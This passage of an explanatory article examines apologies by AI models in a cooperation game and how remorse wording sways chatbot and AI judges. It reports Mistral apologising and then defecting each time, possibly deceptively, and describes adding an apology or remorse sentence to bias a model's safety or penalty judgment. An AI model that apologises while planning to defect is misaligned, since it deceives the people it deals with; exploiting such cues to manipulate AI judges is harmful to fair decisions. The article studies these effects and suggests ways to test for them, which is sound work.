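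Mistral may have made the same mistake. In the records with compensation, it apologised all 30 times the other player had exploited it, saying it wanted to rebuild trust. It then defected each time, and the other player cooperated in 21 of those rounds. Its messages had encouraged both players to choose Option A. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not tell whether Mistral understood the options, so its apologies may have been deceptive or merely confused.

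The next table shows what happened in the first experiment, without compensation, after one player had exploited the other.

| Model | Exploiter's decision | Exploiter cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Apologised | 73% | 76% |
| Claude | Did not apologise | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apologised | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini | Apologised | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral | Apologised | 48% | 21% |

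GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always acted in keeping with their apologies, but the victims often defected anyway. Cooperating again is the closest a victim can come to forgiving in this game, although the victim could also be trying to limit its own penalties. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it apologised and 94 per cent if it did not.

Compensation had no consistent relationship with cooperation either. These results are for apologies with compensation after one player had exploited the other.

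| Model | Compensated apologies | Average points taken on | Exploiter cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

According to costly signalling theory, a player who gives something up to apologise should usually intend to cooperate, yet Claude defected after nine of its 14 apologies that came with compensation. One reason could be that the compensation was not much of a sacrifice, since the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties had no further effect.

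### Why the game cannot show whether apologies work

Both players cooperated after all eight of Gemini's compensated apologies. After its 22 apologies without compensation, Gemini always cooperated but the victim defected 18 times. The difference could mean that compensation is very effective, but Gemini chose when to offer it. It may have compensated mostly in one version of the game, or written more convincing messages when it did, and either could have affected the victim's decision.

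Claude's apologies show how large this problem could be. After exploiting the other player, Claude apologised in about 70 per cent of cases when both players had apologised after the earlier round, but in 23 per cent when only Claude had. Suppose the earlier round also affects cooperation, and apologising has no effect. The cooperation rates below are invented.

| Who apologised after the earlier round | Records | Claude apologises now | Claude cooperates next, whether or not it apologises |
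|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 100 | 70 | 90% |
| Only Claude | 100 | 23 | 40% |

Claude would then cooperate in

(70 × 0.90 + 23 × 0.40) ÷ 93 ≈ 78%

of the records in which it apologised, and in

(30 × 0.90 + 77 × 0.40) ÷ 107 ≈ 54%

of the others. The gap of 24 points comes entirely from the earlier round.

Researchers could solve this problem by assigning apologies at random. The existing set-up would make that fairly easy, because before their next move the players learn from a new prompt who apologised. Researchers could add an apology that a player never made, or remove one that it did make, and leave the rest of the information unchanged. They could also pair different models, since two copies of Mistral may share a misunderstanding that another model would not have.

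### Remorse added for effect

Suppose your manager pastes the colleague's account of the stolen analysis into a chatbot and asks for a fair penalty. If the colleague expects this, they can easily add a sentence of remorse.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much an opening apology affects models' judgments of the safety of other models' answers. They took answers to potentially unsafe requests, such as one for a series of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and made a copy of each that began with an apology for being unable to respond. The rest of the answer was unchanged, so a good judge should have called the two equally safe.

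Of the 11 models tested, nine tended to prefer the version of an answer that included an apology. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, Command R Plus was nearly unaffected, and Command R usually preferred the version without one. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from different models, where adding an apology changed an answer's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Combining several models' judgments reduced the effect but did not remove it.

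These models are now old, and the apologies were for declining a request rather than for doing wrong, but the likely explanation could still apply to remorse. Safe answers often begin with an apology, so a model can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Similarly, a model that has learned to link remorse with leniency could respond to words of remorse whether or not the person has acknowledged anything.

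Models also make it easier to write a remorseful letter. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* describes a New Zealand arson case in which the defendant submitted apology letters. Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge, and concluded from the results that AI had written the defendant's letters too. If anyone can produce a moving letter in seconds, a judge can learn very little from it about whether the defendant is sorry. Using AI doesn't prove that someone is insincere, though, and it could help a person who is sorry but writes badly.

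Your manager could test the chatbot by submitting the case several times with the remorseful sentence and several times without it, each in a new conversation. If expressing remorse changes the answer, the chatbot has not necessarily made a mistake, since remorse can count as an admission or as a reason for a lighter penalty.

Deleting all mention of remorse would stop the colleague from manipulating the chatbot, but it would also hide something that many people think should count. The manager could instead give the chatbot only the facts when asking how wrong the theft was, then include the colleague's statement when asking about the penalty.
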